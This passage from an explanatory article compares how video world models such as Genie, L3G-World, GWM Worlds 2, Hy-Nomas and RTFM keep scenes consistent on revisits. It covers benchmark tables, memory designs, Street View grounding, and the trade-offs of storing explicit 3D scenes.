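Choi and colleagues tested nine systems on 481-frame sequences (about 20 seconds at 24 frames per second) in which the camera went out and then retraced its path. They compared matching frames from the two halves. In each pair of scores, the first is pixel accuracy in decibels (higher is better), and the second is a perceptual difference calculated by an image-recognition network (lower is better). DL3DV and RealEstate10K are collections of footage of real places.

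| Model | Memory | DL3DV | RealEstate10K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yume 1.5 | Earlier frames | 13.7 / 0.66 | 15.2 / 0.63 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Earlier frames | 12.3 / 0.54 | 18.0 / 0.44 |
| GEN3C | 3D points | 13.5 / 0.47 | 16.6 / 0.36 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 3D points | 13.6 / 0.49 | 17.3 / 0.31 |
| NeoVerse | 3D Gaussians | 13.5 / 0.65 | 12.9 / 0.64 |
| L3G-World | Latent 3D Gaussians | 16.0 / 0.37 | 18.4 / 0.27 |
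| L3G-World Fast | Latent 3D Gaussians | 14.6 / 0.43 | 16.2 / 0.44 |

The table leaves out three more systems based on 3D points, all of which had a larger perceptual difference than Lyra 2.0.

Only the full L3G-World beat both frame-based models in both collections on pixel accuracy, but GEN3C and Lyra 2.0 also did so on perceptual difference. The perceptual score is probably the fairer measure here, because Matrix-Game's pictures of RealEstate10K scenes were poor, and a blurry picture has fewer details that can fail to match. L3G-World's developers trained it on footage from the same two collections, an advantage its rivals may have lacked.

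L3G-World loses much of its lead when it runs live. Its Fast version uses fewer denoising passes and generates 9 frames per second on one H100 processor, at a lower resolution than Genie 4's. It did no better than Matrix-Game on RealEstate10K.

Other hybrids store something less rigid than a 3D model. *WorldCrafter* uses compact features from a network trained on 3D tasks, without building an explicit scene, and reports that revisited places matched their earlier appearance 47.6% better than with the strongest rival method. *GROME* (2026) adds separate memories for fixed structure and for moving things to an existing video model, without retraining it. This split directly addresses the problem of the two women, because the system no longer has to treat a person as part of the platform.

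### Keeping the lock in a record

None of these geometric memories would keep the door locked. That takes a record of events, and two recent systems have parts of one.

Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a world model whose prompt has two layers. The first holds what persists, including the setting, the characters and "laws" such as gravity. The second lists actions with their start and end times. The model always has access to the first layer and the opening frame, while older generated frames drop out of a sliding window.

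The first layer could specify that a door is locked from the start, but if the user locks it during play, that event is lost once its frames leave the window. Runway acknowledges that making full use of the model can require separate software to track the state of the world. For the cottage, this software could store "locked" and, when the user presses the handle, issue the instruction "the handle turns, but the door stays shut".

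*Hy-Nomas* (Tencent Hy Visual Generation Team, 2026) makes a similar split. Its video model can use scene descriptions throughout a session, but it can use an action's text only during that action, because a character told to turn a key might otherwise keep turning it. The model has to infer the results of past actions from earlier frames. This works when the result is visible, as with a broken vase, but not when a lock looks the same locked or unlocked.

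However, Hy-Nomas also has a helper model that reads all the user's earlier requests and all the generated video before it writes the next caption, so it could mention there that the user had locked the door. Like Gemini's guidance of Genie 4, this depends on a language model identifying the relevant fact when it is needed.

A developer can also move the whole scene into a game engine. KrASIA reports that Tencent's HY-World 2.0 generates editable 3D scenes that users can export to Unity and Unreal Engine. The developer can then give the door a real lock. But as *Game Worlds on Tap* pointed out about an early World Labs system, outside software still has to supply the physics, the player's character and the other game mechanics.

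### How current systems compare

| System | Type of memory | Speed and hardware | Session limit | Memory horizon | Measured consistency, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Rolling window, according to press reports | 24 fps, Google's cloud | 120 seconds for developers | Undisclosed | None published |
| Genie 3 | Earlier frames | 24 fps, Google's cloud | 60 seconds when Project Genie launched; 3 minutes since November 2026, according to overfeed.news | Up to 1 minute | Geometry 0.82 from old views and 0.52 from new ones, by outside researchers |
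| GWM Worlds 2 | Sliding window, opening frame and prompt | 24 fps | None | Undisclosed | None published |
| Hy-Nomas | Sliding window and text history | One RTX 4090 | None stated; 100-second example | Bounded window for video | Human comparisons, by its developers |
| RTFM (World Labs) | Frames with 3D positions | One H100 | None | Unlimited, according to the company | None published |
| Frameboy (World Labs) | Frames with 3D positions | Up to 15 fps, cloud processors | None stated | | None published |
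| HiDream-O1-World | 3D spatial memory | | | | 88.0 for consistency on WBench, an outside benchmark |
| L3G-World Fast | Latent 3D Gaussians | 9 fps, one H100 | None stated | As long as the Gaussians are stored | 20-second return trips, by its developers |

A system without a session limit can still forget. Runway says GWM Worlds 2 can run indefinitely but calls its long-term memory "imperfect".

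The Hy-Nomas entry is about graphics memory, not speed. The model can generate a 100-second video at close to 720p on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, using 20.5 gigabytes of the card's memory. To fit, it moves idle parts of the system off the card, which slows it down. Its developers report that human judges preferred it overall to Genie 3, LingBot-World v2 and Happy Oyster. Their 280 test cases include return visits.

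World Labs makes the boldest claim about memory. It says in *RTFM* (2025) that users can interact with the model forever and "the world will never be forgotten". RTFM looks up stored frames by camera position, so the computation per frame doesn't grow. But the company left worlds that change to future work. Its newer demo, described in *Frameboy* (2026), lets users move the camera through a scene in real time.

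HiDream-O1-World, from the Chinese company HiDream.ai, combines stored geometry with learning during the session. Anhui News' *HiDream.ai Releases Interactive 'World Model'* (2026) reports that the model continuously records the shape of the scene and the positions of objects. Its WBench score comes from a company press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz (2026), though Meituan and Fudan University developed the benchmark independently. WBench's 289 cases average fewer than four interactions each, making them much shorter than a ten-minute walk.

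Speed is no longer the main obstacle. GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system* reports that Waypoint 1.5 runs at up to 60 frames per second at 720p on consumer hardware, more than twice Genie 4's rate.

### Street View as an outside reference

Before Genie 4 came out, Google announced at its I/O developer conference that it would add real locations from Street View to Project Genie, heise online reported. Unlike everything else in the model's context, Street View photographs come from a camera in the real world, so they contain no accumulated errors, and anyone can compare the generated street with them.

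This could fix the misplaced café in the earlier example, since a photograph shows which corner it is on. But if the photographs only supply the starting view, the street can drift like any other scene. If the system retrieves the right photograph whenever the user returns to a corner, it can correct the café's position each time, however long the session has lasted.

A model has to invent whatever its input photos don't show. In one of World Labs' demonstrations, Atlas generated an aerial view of a property from a single ground-level photo of the garden. It got the garden right but made up the buildings. With a second photo it got the cottage right, and with a third it got the main house right. Street View covers many streets densely, but few back gardens or living rooms.

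The photographs also show a street at one moment, perhaps years ago, including any van parked there at the time. The model can't use them to determine where a pedestrian went or whether the user locked a door.

### Is an explicit 3D scene worth having?

DeepMind mainly argues that a model has more freedom without a separately stored scene. When they launched Project Genie, Rivas and colleagues contrasted Genie 3, which generates the path ahead as the user moves and interacts, with "static 3D snapshots". If a user types "a flood carries the cottage away", a frame-by-frame model only has to generate the next frames. A system with stored geometry also has to remove the cottage from the stored scene, or the cottage may return when the user looks back.

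World Labs, although best known for stored 3D scenes, has made a second argument for learning from video instead. In its RTFM announcement, the company says that hand-designed 3D structures don't easily improve with more data and computing power, whereas a network trained on video does. RTFM learned reflections and shadows from video alone. Without a good memory, however, such a network would have to attend to well over 100 million tokens to keep an hour of 4K video at 60 frames per second consistent, which the company says is too expensive on current hardware.

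The argument for storing the scene is that it helps keep places consistent when a user returns to them and lets software check facts about the scene. A program can read the position of a wall or a checkers piece from a record, but has to estimate it from a picture. Stored scenes also outlast the session. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Marble's users can download their worlds as 3D models, while a Genie 4 world is gone when its session ends. However, World Labs itself calls persistent 3D geometry at scale "a really really hard problem".

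Stored geometry seems the better choice for a film set or a building, because users care most about the parts that don't move. DeepMind's approach is better suited to a story in which anything can happen, and Genie 3's strong revisit scores show that it can work over short periods without a 3D scene.

Software could store a door's lock state ("locked = true") beside Genie 4 without any 3D geometry, and the model could still draw the door in any style. The difficult part would be making sure that the generated door stays shut.
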